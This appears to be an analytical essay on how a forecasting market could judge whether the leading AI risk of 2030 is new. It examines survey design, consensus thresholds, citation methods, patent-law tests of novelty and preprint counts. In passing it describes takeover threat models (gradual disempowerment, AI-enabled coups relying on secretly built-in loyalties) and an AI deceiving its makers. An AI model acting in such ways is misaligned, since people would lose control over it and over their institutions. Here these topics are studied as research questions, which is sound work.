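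Probabilities look more precise, but someone else must still decide how a likely small harm compares with an unlikely huge one. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking researchers for the probability of human extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Phrasing also affects such estimates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that rewording the question can shift experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

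The wording of even a simple question can distort how much experts appear to agree. Vickers and colleagues asked scientists whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. The team suspected the phrase was the cause, since it can sound awkward to scientists there. Six months later they asked instead whether scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus is the cause, and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. Fewer people replied to the second survey, so part of the 21-point rise may come from who they were. Still, if wording can affect answers on a settled matter, a survey that asks about the "main risk" without explaining the phrase could also mismeasure agreement.

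### How much agreement is enough

The lowest threshold is a plurality, where more people choose one risk than any other. With 24 risks on the list, a risk can win a plurality with very little support. A majority requires more than half. Delphi researchers often ask for 75%. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which used a Delphi panel to write a reporting guideline for Delphi studies, kept an item only if at least 75% of respondents rated it 6 or 7 out of 7. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* required 75% in two consecutive ratings, so that a brief swing of opinion would not count.

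Other studies grade consensus by strength. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* defines a strong consensus as agreement of 95% or more, a moderate one as 61% to 94% and a weak one as 51% to 60%. A bare majority would therefore count as a consensus among those psychiatrists but not among the veterinary nurses.

These thresholds suit questions about separate items, such as whether to include each one in a guideline. An expert can endorse every item on such a list but can rank only one risk first. If the Manifold question required 75% of researchers to name the same main risk, the answer would almost certainly be no, however AI developed. If a plurality were enough, the answer could be yes even when nearly three quarters of researchers named other risks. The best reading of "generally considered" seems to be that more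 than half of researchers rank the same risk first, though that is still a demanding standard.

Whatever threshold researchers choose for consensus, they have to set it before they see the results. *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reprints a checklist for Delphi studies, which includes defining consensus in advance and stating what the researchers will do if they don't reach it.

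Saeri and colleagues drew on reviews of consensus criteria, including one by Diamond and colleagues (2014), and wrote a stricter rule. At least 90% of ratings had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and most experts had to choose the median itself. ("Most" means over 60% in the methods section but over 50% in a supplement.) They applied the rule to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not to the severity estimates, which were not single ratings.

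Under a rule like this, every risk can reach consensus even when the experts are evenly split over which one matters most. Imagine that 100 experts rate five risks from 1 to 5. Each expert gives a 5 to the risk they consider worst and a 4 to the others, and each risk is considered worst by 20 experts. Every risk then gets 80 fours and 20 fives. The median is 4, all the ratings are within one point of it and 80% are exactly on it, so all five risks pass the MIT rule. They also pass a 75% rule, since everyone rated every risk at least 4. If the organisers had instead asked each expert to name the main risk, the five risks would have tied at 20%.

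Field's results show wide agreement that catastrophic risks deserve concern, but we can't infer from this how many respondents would rank those risks first. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, enough to pass a 75% threshold. But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. These views are compatible, because a risk can deserve some concern and still get too much.

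### How the list of risks can decide the winner

Two similar risks on a survey can split the votes of experts who would choose either, as similar candidates do in an election, and a third risk can then rank first with less support. Among the MIT panel's top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks had 26.8%, disinformation and influence 22.1% and loss of consensus reality 21.6%. Someone could reasonably treat the last two as a single risk to public knowledge.

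Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have chosen the merged risk. The low figure assumes that everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation, and the high figure assumes that nobody chose both. If the two choices were unrelated, about 5% would have chosen both, and the merged risk would have about 39%. The real overlap is probably larger, because people worried about one are probably more likely to worry about the other. But weapons and cyberattacks would stay ahead only if at least 16.9% of the panel had chosen both, which is 78% of those who chose loss of consensus reality. Merging the risks would also free up a choice for experts who had chosen both, and some might use it on weapons and cyberattacks.

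Other risks can also be merged. Combining weapons and cyberattacks with the overlapping category of dangerous capabilities would give between 26.8% and 48.4%, and the top-ranked risk might change again. Splitting a category can change the order too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. If half of its supporters had weapons in mind and half cyberattacks, each would have 13.4%, and power centralization would come first with 23.5%.

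Open questions only postpone the problem, because researchers still have to group the answers afterward. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. They also counted the people who mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The total was nearly 25%, more than twice the share of any single category. The four separate shares add up to 26.8%, so few people mentioned more than one of them.

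Their best-known finding, that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk, is partly a result of the same sorting. "Alignment and control" is a separate category with 4.0%, "advanced AI" has 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Together with existential risk they could reach 10.4%, just below malicious use, the largest category at 10.6%. Not everyone in those categories fears extinction, and the combined figure would still be a small minority. But merging power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development and the conduct of tech companies could give as much as 13.0%, more than malicious use if that category were left unmerged. Whoever sorts the answers in 2030 could therefore put any of several risks first without misreporting any answers.

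A new risk may be especially vulnerable to splitting, because researchers often take a while to settle on a name. One partial remedy is to publish results for both narrow and broad categories. The MIT list groups its 24 risks into seven domains, and a risk that leads on both counts has a much stronger claim than one that leads on only one of them. But the domains contain between two and six risks each, so the larger ones have an advantage.

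The other remedy is a ranked ballot. Suppose 40 of 100 experts put weapons first, 31 disinformation and 29 loss of consensus reality. Weapons would win on first choices alone. Under instant-runoff voting, the counter eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. If all 29 had put disinformation second, disinformation would win by 60 to 40. This works only if the ballot includes the right options, and it won't include a risk that the organisers have never heard of.

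### Evidence that needs no new poll

Nobody has promised to survey researchers in 2030, so a judge may have to rely on what they have already written. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman developed a way to measure agreement from citations. They collected papers about a scientific claim and mapped which ones cited which. When scientists disagree, the papers tend to form groups that mostly cite their own members. As the scientists come to agree, those divisions matter less to the structure of the whole network, according to a summary on the grants database Grantome.

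A common measure of such divisions is modularity, the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share expected to do so by chance. With two camps of equal size, about half of all citations would stay inside by chance, so modularity is 0.4 if 90% actually stay inside and 0.05 if 55% do. At 0.05, the division has almost disappeared. A researcher can calculate modularity for each year and look for the point at which it falls and stays low.

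Shwed and Bearman tried their method on six matters that scientists now regard as settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They then looked at two disputes, over whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* describes different paths a field can take. Climate researchers kept answering questions and moving on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, because scientists were responding to irrelevant outside criticism and had no real dispute among themselves.

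*Symmetry Is Beautiful* is a reply to Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, who objected that the method doesn't separate positive citations from negative ones. A citation that disputes a paper counts the same as one that builds on it, so two camps that constantly attacked each other in print could look like a united field.

Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, used a related network that links papers when they cite the same sources. Modularity in both journals dropped sharply in the late 1990s, after the journals began to label articles by discipline. It rose over the whole period, but that could easily be because researchers specialised rather than because they disagreed more.

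A more basic difficulty for AI risk is that the method dates agreement on a claim that many papers discuss, and few papers discuss whether one danger of AI is greater than all the others. Researchers who study algorithmic bias and those who study bioweapons have little reason to cite each other, so their papers would form separate clusters even if everyone privately agreed on the main risk. Citation networks could help show that researchers had come to accept a new danger as real, but not that they rank it first.

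Joint statements are easier to read, but they have the opposite weakness, since they record only who agrees. Vickers and colleagues give the example of the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that has collected over 1,000 signatures from "scientists" who doubt the theory of evolution. The signatories include mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. By that broad definition there are at least 10 million scientists, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. But 500 signatures could mean a great deal in a field of a few thousand specialists.

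The wording of a statement matters as much as the number of people who sign it. In May 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence compared AI with other threats to humanity, but not extinction with other dangers of AI, so someone more worried about surveillance or unemployment could have signed it in good conscience.

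Assessment reports use evidence more carefully, but their conclusions depend on who writes them. Vickers and colleagues remark that anyone who wanted a very high figure for agreement on climate change could poll only people who wrote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports. The closest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, doesn't rank risks, so it can't yet settle the question. If a later edition clearly ranked a new danger first, that would be strong evidence of what its authors and advisers thought, but weaker evidence of what everyone else thought.

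### A ten-second poll

Vickers and colleagues designed their poll to be quick enough to repeat whenever someone wants to know what scientists think. In June 2023, 30 philosophers and social scientists arranged for 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to receive a very short email, nearly always from someone at their own institution. The email linked to a single statement with five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each link worked only once, so nobody could vote twice or pass the survey to friends.

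They received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9%. They compare this with 7% for a recent survey on research integrity and 25% for the leading survey on climate change. Only 0.3% of recipients opted out of further emails. The team has since signed up 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists.

The 93.2% who agreed that a virus causes COVID-19 provide a useful benchmark. Some of the rest may have believed that nothing in science is beyond doubt, while others may have been careless, mischievous or contrarian. If consensus required 95% agreement, scientists wouldn't have reached one on the cause of the pandemic. The percentage also depends on whether neutral answers count and whether "strongly agree" should weigh more than "agree". Vickers and colleagues therefore advise against a fixed threshold and would instead compare each new result with the figure for an established fact, obtained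 in the same way.

The network isn't currently suited to AI. The 2023 poll covered physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences, but not computer science. It also left out scientists in industry, partly because their email addresses are rarely public, and a large share of AI research now happens in companies. But the team has shown that the approach can work for a single field. In February 2024 Vickers emailed 1,176 astrobiologists himself, and 44.6% replied within two weeks, most of them in the first three days.

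Asking about one statement at a time would also recreate the problem with ratings, because a researcher could agree in one poll that misalignment is the main risk of AI and agree in another a month later that cyberattacks are. A better poll would show a short list with a space for "something else" and let people choose one, though this might take a little longer than ten seconds.

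## Deciding whether a risk with precursors counts as new

Even if most researchers in 2030 rank the same danger first, a judge will still have to decide whether it is new, and somebody will almost certainly have described it before 2023. In 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were gaining ground on people day by day, and that people were becoming more subservient to them. A judge who counts Butler's letter as a precursor can dismiss as old every later warning that humans will slowly hand control to AI.

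Whether a risk counts as new can depend on the definition, because a risk can be new in one sense and old in others. It could be new because nobody had stated it by the baseline date, the day from which the judge measures newness, or because few people had heard of it by then. A judge more interested in substance might look for a new causal mechanism, a new kind of harm or a new victim. Under the loosest definition, an old idea counts as new if it has gained new evidence or just more attention.

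### Definitions from workplace safety and conservation

People who look for new dangers professionally tend to define them loosely. OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes an emerging risk as one that is both new and increasing. A risk counts as new if it was previously unknown and comes from a new technology, process, workplace or social change. A long-standing issue also counts as new if changes in public perception or scientific knowledge have led people to see it as a risk. A risk is increasing if its hazards are multiplying, workers are becoming more likely to be exposed to them, or the health effects are getting worse.

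The encyclopaedia's examples show how much this covers. Engineered nanomaterials are new in almost any sense, since industry has only recently begun to make them and nobody fully knows their effects on the body. Office workers have always sat, but researchers have found that sitting for long, unbroken periods is bad even for people who exercise. Experts told EU-OSHA that violence and bullying were not new risks but were a growing concern, yet OSHwiki discusses them under the heading of new and emerging risks.

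An agency that wants employers to act has good reason to define "new" broadly, because including an old hazard does little harm and missing a hazard can lead to deaths. A broad definition is a problem for a bet. If a change in perception makes a risk new, then any risk that rises to first place by 2030 is new because it rose. Environmental harm, for example, would count as new if it ranked first, even though it was already on the MIT study's list in 2025.

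Conservation scientists use a test better suited to the Manifold question. William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues run a yearly horizon scan, a search for issues that may soon affect biodiversity. Participants propose issues and score each from 1 to 1,000, with higher scores for issues that are both little known and likely to have large effects. They also note whether they had heard of each issue before. An issue can still score well if it has appeared only in a few specialist papers, but one that nearly everyone recognises is a weak candidate however serious it is.

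This approach measures whether a community knew about a risk, even if an obscure writer had already described it. But nobody could ask AI researchers in 2023 whether they had heard of the risk that will rank first in 2030, because nobody knew which it would be, and by 2030 their memories will be unreliable. The nearest substitute is a list of risks made at the time. The AI Impacts survey of October 2023 presented researchers with eleven scenarios, and a risk that closely matches one of them can hardly count as unfamiliar.

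### Why being first is a poor test

If a risk counts as old whenever anyone stated it before the baseline date, the history of science suggests that very few risks would count as new. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that scientists working independently keep making the same discoveries, sometimes almost simultaneously and sometimes years apart. Two other sociologists had listed about 150 cases by 1922. Scholars had also kept rediscovering this pattern, and Merton traced the main ingredients of the idea back some 350 years to Francis Bacon. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post from the University of Turku, explains that Merton thought such coincidences reveal the social roots of science, because scientists build on shared knowledge and sharpen their ideas through contact with one another.

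Merton describes how a published finding can go unnoticed and become part of the science only after someone later rediscovers it or has the same idea independently. He compares the first publication to a signal lost in noise that someone has to send again. When several people publish the same idea, their colleagues are more likely to notice it.

In a later book, *On Theoretical Sociology* (1967), he graded earlier versions of an idea by how closely they resemble the later one. A rediscovery has essentially the same content as the original. An anticipation overlaps with the later idea, but its author didn't draw the same conclusions. An adumbration only foreshadows it vaguely. He called the determined search for such hints "adumbrationism" and gave its followers a mocking creed. It holds that a new discovery is not true, that if it is true it is not new, and that if it is both true and new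 it doesn't matter.

Climate change shows why the grades are useful. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. He later wrote that people could look forward to a better climate. Suppose someone in 1950 had bet that the main environmental worry of 2000 would be completely different from those of the day. A strict judge would have ruled that global warming wasn't new because of the 1896 paper, even though Arrhenius had described the mechanism without recognizing the danger.

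Some papers contain the whole idea but go unread for decades. Researchers who study citations call them Sleeping Beauties, a name that *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) credits to van Raan. He measured how long a paper slept, how many citations it received per year during that time, and how many it received in the four years after it woke. The 2015 study found that the most extreme examples became important in a different discipline from the one that first published them. It also notes that existing citation models cannot predict such awakenings, because in all of them a paper that attracts no citations early never attracts any. Similarly, the leading AI risk of 2030 might already be described in an economics or ecology journal that no AI researcher reads. AI researchers could then truthfully say that the idea was new to them, even though it was old.

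A judge who knows which risk won will also struggle to tell a real anticipation from a vague hint. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Groups falsely told that another outcome had occurred also rated that outcome as more likely. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, they still couldn't ignore it.

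His participants also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. This result is more troubling for anyone reading old texts about AI, because a sentence that a reader in 2023 would have skipped may look like a clear warning once the danger is famous. Hindsight can also distort memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened.

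Fischhoff and Paul Slovic later found that people were less prone to this bias if they had to explain how things might have turned out differently. A judge could similarly search the old literature for hints of a risk that experts did not rank first. If those hints are just as common, the ones that seem to foretell the top-ranked risk mean very little.

### The case against ignoring precursors

If judges dismiss every precursor as vague or obscure, anyone can make an old danger count as new by giving it a fresh name and a more detailed story. Scientists have a motive to do this because, as Merton says, their profession puts an unhealthy emphasis on originality. Other scientists will have a motive to object. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud had shown an interest in who had an idea first, although Freud's biographer claimed that such questions bored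 him. AI researchers probably care about credit too, so a judge in 2030 can expect some of them to insist that the danger is unprecedented and others to cite blog posts in which they warned of it years earlier.

The Manifold question's title is about whether people completely misunderstand AI risk today, which is another reason to take precursors seriously. Suppose that by 2023 a few specialists had described the leading danger of 2030 in detail, and their colleagues had read and debated the work but decided that other things mattered more. Those colleagues would have underrated the danger, but it would be odd to say they had never understood it.

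Whether a risk counts as new also depends on who had already read about it. An essay with 300 readers is obscure among the many thousands of people who publish on machine learning, but it would be common knowledge in AI safety if that field had only 300 people and all of them had read it. Ignoring everything outside mainstream journals would therefore mean later counting as new much of what safety researchers already discuss.

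### How patent law handles the same problem

Patent examiners use two legal tests to decide whether an idea with precursors is new. In the United States, an invention fails the novelty test if a single earlier document discloses every element of it, arranged in the same way, with enough detail for a skilled person to make it. For the second test, the examiner may combine several documents, and the invention fails if the whole of it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the inventor applied.

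In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court also warned judges against using hindsight to read an invention back into earlier documents. It let them consider evidence from outside those documents, such as whether people had long wanted a solution and whether others had tried and failed to find one.

For an AI risk, the first test would be whether a single text from before the baseline date described the whole danger, including its cause, the steps that lead to harm, and who is harmed. A line in a novel would not be enough, nor would ten papers that each contained only part of the idea. The second test would be whether a competent researcher who knew the literature in 2023 would have identified the danger without much effort. Together, the tests are a reasonable compromise between treating every earlier hint as proof that a risk isn't new and ignoring earlier hints altogether.

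However, the comparison with patent law does not hold for obscure documents, because the number of people who have read a document hardly matters in patent law. In 1986 an American appeals court rejected an application partly because of a doctoral thesis in the library of the University of Freiburg, and held that one catalogued copy could be enough. That makes sense when the purpose is to stop inventors from monopolising what the public already has. But when the question is about researchers' opinions, a thesis that none of them had read is no evidence of what they believed.

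Patent applicants must also write down exactly what they claim to have invented. Nobody does this for a risk, so its proponents can describe it narrowly when asked whether it is new and broadly when asked whether it is important. The obviousness test can give the wrong answer. An obvious invention doesn't deserve a patent, but if researchers in 2023 overlooked a danger that any of them could have worked out in an afternoon, they would have badly misunderstood AI risk.

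### Categories that can absorb anything

Another rule from patent law would help here. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, an earlier disclosure of copper destroys the novelty of a claim to metal in general. An earlier disclosure of metal usually doesn't destroy the novelty of a claim to copper, because a broad term doesn't reveal everything it covers.

The creator of the Manifold question did the opposite when he filed AI-enabled bioterrorism under "lack of security in critical applications". He could have excluded it just because people had already discussed it. If "security" covers engineered viruses, it can just as well cover fraud, privacy, unreliable systems and dangerous capabilities. Unemployment covers the devaluation of human effort, and fairness covers discrimination. Misalignment is itself one of the 24 risks in the MIT study, and it arguably also covers some of the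 ways in which many AI agents might interact. These four categories alone cover about half of the 24 risks.

With a little more effort, the other half can also be made to fit the labels. Disinformation can be classed as a lack of security in elections, power centralization as a problem of equity, and the mistreatment of AI systems as a failure of inclusion. Nobody reading the four labels in 2023 would have thought of these dangers, but it is easy to find a label that fits a danger once it is famous.

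A judge who reads a short list of known risks literally can also make the reverse mistake and call a known risk new. Power centralization, the MIT panel's second-ranked concern in 2025, isn't among the market's four examples. If it came first in 2030, this judge would have to call it "completely different", even though a large majority of researchers in the 2023 survey were already seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI.

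A judge could avoid such labels by describing each risk by its features. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses six dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI system or several are involved, and whether the causal chain is linear. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. A judge could compare this profile with that of a familiar risk to see where they differ. But the paper marks the other three dimensions as variable, so only three can be compared, and the judge must still decide how many differences make a risk completely different.

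### Gradual disempowerment

Three risks that have attracted more attention since 2023 show how much the definitions differ. The best known is probably gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people's loss of influence over one can speed up their loss of influence over the others. Humanity could permanently lose control without any single transformative advance in AI or any openly hostile system.

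Earlier writers had come close to describing this risk. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong. In the slower one, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction. Society drifts away from what people really want, and people gradually lose the ability to change its course. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined companies that automate everything, including their own management, and trade increasingly with one another. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, without any single system seizing power.

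A judge who asked only whether anyone had stated the risk before 2023 would probably call it old. The risk has a stronger claim to being new under the patent standard for novelty, because neither Christiano's slow scenario nor Critch's describes how the economy, the state and culture each weaken people's control over the others, which is central to the 2025 paper. Christiano's scenario depends mainly on the gap between what people want and what they can measure, and Critch's depends mainly on competition between companies.

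It is harder to say whether the combination was obvious. Kulveit and colleagues say they are generalising from earlier work on how AI affects these systems in isolation, and cite Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) and Brinkmann and colleagues (2023). But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, calls them a "new class" and contrasts them with the conventional story of a sudden takeover. It names four similar accounts from 2025, by different groups of authors. These look rather like one of Merton's multiple discoveries, which would suggest that the idea was obvious by then, though it may not have been obvious in 2023.

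The answer also depends on whose version of the risk the judge reads. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a flowchart of the scenario in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford basic needs. That is technological unemployment with a much worse outcome, and unemployment is one of the market's four examples. The paper also defines gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The Kulveit version needs no critical event, because the erosion of human influence is itself the catastrophe.

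Most AI researchers in 2023 wouldn't have known the term, but they had come across parts of the idea. The AI Impacts survey included two scenarios close to it, one on economic powerlessness and one on the shrinking role of humans in decisions.

### Seizing power with the help of AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to overthrow a government has always needed other people, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and that these people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group, or even one person, might no longer need their cooperation. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or the head of a company, or someone might secretly build in a loyalty that is hard to detect. A small group might also get exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at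 things like weapons design, strategy or hacking.

The fear that AI will concentrate power is much older. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In 2014, the economist Noah Smith argued that once robot armies became cheaper than human infantry, ordinary people would lose the leverage their numbers give them. His argument is close to the central argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*, although he was writing about drones and did not discuss secret loyalties.

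A judge who looks only at the outcome will call this an old risk, since people have feared dictatorship for thousands of years. If the judge considers the mechanism, secret loyalties in particular seem to deserve some credit for novelty, but computer scientists had known since at least 2017 that someone could plant hidden behaviour in a machine-learning system during training. The risk is most clearly not new by the familiarity test, because a large majority of researchers in 2023 already took AI-assisted authoritarian rule seriously.

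### Harm to AI systems themselves

The four risks in the Manifold question all concern harm to people. If AI systems can suffer, training or using them could harm the systems themselves, perhaps in enormous numbers. The question doesn't require the victims to be human, though many readers would assume it does.

This idea has many precursors. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", includes a humanitarian league that campaigns on behalf of the robots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an advanced AI might do to conscious minds it simulates. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed that governments ban research until 2050 if it risks creating artificial suffering. The following year, newspapers around the world reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed the company's chatbot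 LaMDA was sentient. Nearly all AI researchers must have heard about this, though most dismissed his claim.

The idea was therefore familiar in 2023, but hardly anyone treated it as a leading risk. It has since become more respectable. A group of philosophers and AI researchers published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* in 2024, and Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025. If experts ranked this risk first in 2030, that would be the most dramatic change of the three, because researchers would have changed their minds about who could be a victim.

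### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each meaning of "new" to the three risks, with 2023 as the baseline.

| Meaning of "new" | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure of power with AI help | Harm to AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had stated it | No | No | No |
| Few researchers had heard of it | Partly, as they knew pieces of it but not the whole | No, except perhaps for secret loyalties | No |
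| Its mechanism is new | Partly, in the way that losses in the economy, state and culture reinforce one another | Partly, in secret loyalties | Unclear, because nobody knows what would harm an AI system |
| The harm or victim is new | No | No | Yes, compared with the market's four examples |
| The evidence or attention is new | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests in the top and bottom rows are the easiest to apply and the least useful. No risk passes the top test, and it is hard to imagine one that would unless it came from a technology nobody had foreseen. Every risk passes the bottom test, because researchers cannot move a minor danger to first place without giving it more attention. Using that test would therefore reduce the question to whether the ranking will change.

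Familiarity seems the best test to start with. It suits a question about how researchers' views will change, and it matches the market creator's aim in saying that obscure precursors shouldn't count. But it isn't sufficient, because an unfamiliar danger can still be a minor variation on a famous one. If researchers discovered an unexpected way for an AI system to deceive its makers, few people would have heard of it in 2023, but it would still be misalignment.

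A forecasting question therefore needs a second condition about substance, and a new harm or victim is easier to recognise than a new mechanism. Mechanisms can be divided almost without limit, and new ones appear in technical papers all the time. But a test based only on harms would reject nearly every risk, because people can suffer in only so many ways, and most of those were familiar long before computers.

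A practical way to judge whether a mechanism is new is to ask if solving the known problems would also remove it. Making every AI system do exactly what its owner wants wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies that own these systems could still compete to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that preventing hostile AI may not be enough if society's basic institutions stop following human values. Generous support for people without jobs would address more of the problem, particularly if people could no longer afford to live, but it wouldn't restore their political influence. Better security would help against secret loyalties, but not against a president who openly orders an AI army to ignore the courts.

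If a risk must be both unfamiliar in 2023 and different in substance to count as new, the seizure of power and harm to AI systems both fail because they were already familiar, even though harm to AI systems is the most different of the three. Gradual disempowerment comes closest to passing. A judge could reasonably call it new after focusing on the feedback between institutions, or not new after seeing mainly job losses and Christiano's essay.

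## Counting papers and categories to test for newness

The creator of the Manifold question proposed to settle arguments like this one by counting preprints, with a threshold of half the count for the least popular of his four examples. Let n be the number of preprints on the topic, and n₁ to n₄ the numbers on misalignment, unemployment, security and fairness. The topic counts as known when

n ≥ ½ × the smallest of n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄.

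The sensible date for all five counts is the day the market opened, because he defined "today" that way. His comment on Manifold also refers to preprints "as of now", which could mean the day he wrote it. He gave no counts or search terms.

### Applying the rule

Real counts exist for something close to two of the four examples. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compiled 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics, then used a language model to check the papers that matched. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

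If safety stands in for misalignment and ethics for fairness, the smaller count is 2,874, and the threshold is half of that, 1,437. If papers that match both lists count towards both topics, the smaller count rises to 3,483 and the threshold to about 1,742. A topic with 1,600 papers would then be new instead of known. These figures are from 2025 and leave out unemployment and security, either of which could have the smallest count.

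The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose a judge in 2030 has to decide whether gradual disempowerment was already known. She chooses search terms for each of the five topics and counts the matching papers submitted before the market opened. Her narrow search uses one or two standard phrases for each topic, and her wider search adds related terms, such as "automation" together with "jobs".

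| Topic | Narrow search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 600 | 1,500 |
| Technological unemployment | 40 | 400 |
| Lack of security in critical applications | 900 | 3,000 |
| Fairness, equity and inclusion | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| **Threshold (half the smallest count)** | **20** | **200** |
| Gradual disempowerment | 60 | 150 |

In the narrow search, the judge finds 60 papers about gradual disempowerment, above the threshold of 20, so the risk counts as already known. In the wider search, she finds 150, below the threshold of 200, so it counts as new, even though she has found more than twice as many papers about it. The answer changes because she also finds ten times as many papers about jobs, which raises the threshold.

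The name she uses for the candidate matters just as much. A search for "gradual disempowerment" would find hardly anything from before 2025, so the risk would count as new whichever terms she used for the other topics. She has to search for the idea in the words people used at the time, which means deciding which older papers were about the same thing, a decision the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

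Search terms also pick up the wrong papers. "Alignment" can refer to DNA sequences, and "fairness" to the way a network shares its bandwidth. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. A judge can correct for this by reading a random sample. If only 70 of 100 sampled results for "fairness" are about AI treating people unfairly, a count of 5,000 papers falls to about 3,500. Papers the search missed are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many there are.

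Using the wrong date can also distort a count, because arXiv lets users search by original submission date or latest revision date. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, counted papers in theoretical high-energy physics to see whether AI was flooding the field. He found 1,192 for December 2025, up from 780 a year earlier. A reader pointed out that he had used the revision date. The count by original submission date was 855, up from 815.

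Counting papers by revision date also lowers the totals for older months. December 2022 had 800 papers by original date but only 634 by revision date, presumably because authors had since revised many of them. A judge in 2030 who counted this way would undercount the papers of 2023, especially on topics where authors kept revising their work.

### Topics that arXiv misses

Economists mostly post their working papers outside arXiv, for instance on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN). Technological unemployment may therefore have the fewest papers on arXiv even though economists have studied it for decades. A new economic danger could also look obscure there when it is well known to economists.

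The creator's wording, "arxiv or equivalent", could include SSRN, but the judge would then have to count papers on all five topics there too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an economic risk has 15 preprints on arXiv and 400 on SSRN. If the judge searches only arXiv, the risk falls below the threshold of 20 and counts as new. Now suppose SSRN adds 50 papers on misalignment, 2,000 on unemployment and a few hundred on each of the other two examples. Misalignment becomes the least popular example, with 650 papers, and the threshold rises to 325. The economic risk has 415 papers in total, so it counts as already known.

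Forum posts aren't preprints, so they don't count. Read literally, the rule means a risk would count as new even if safety specialists had debated it for years in three thousand LessWrong posts, as long as few of them had written it up for arXiv. AI safety researchers do much of their arguing on forums, and both essays that came close to describing gradual disempowerment, Christiano's and Critch's, appeared there.

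Another Manifold question, about which AI risks will gain global attention, relies on a website's search-trend data rather than on preprints. This method would detect a topic wherever researchers discuss it, but only if the public also searches for it.

### Comparing counts from different years

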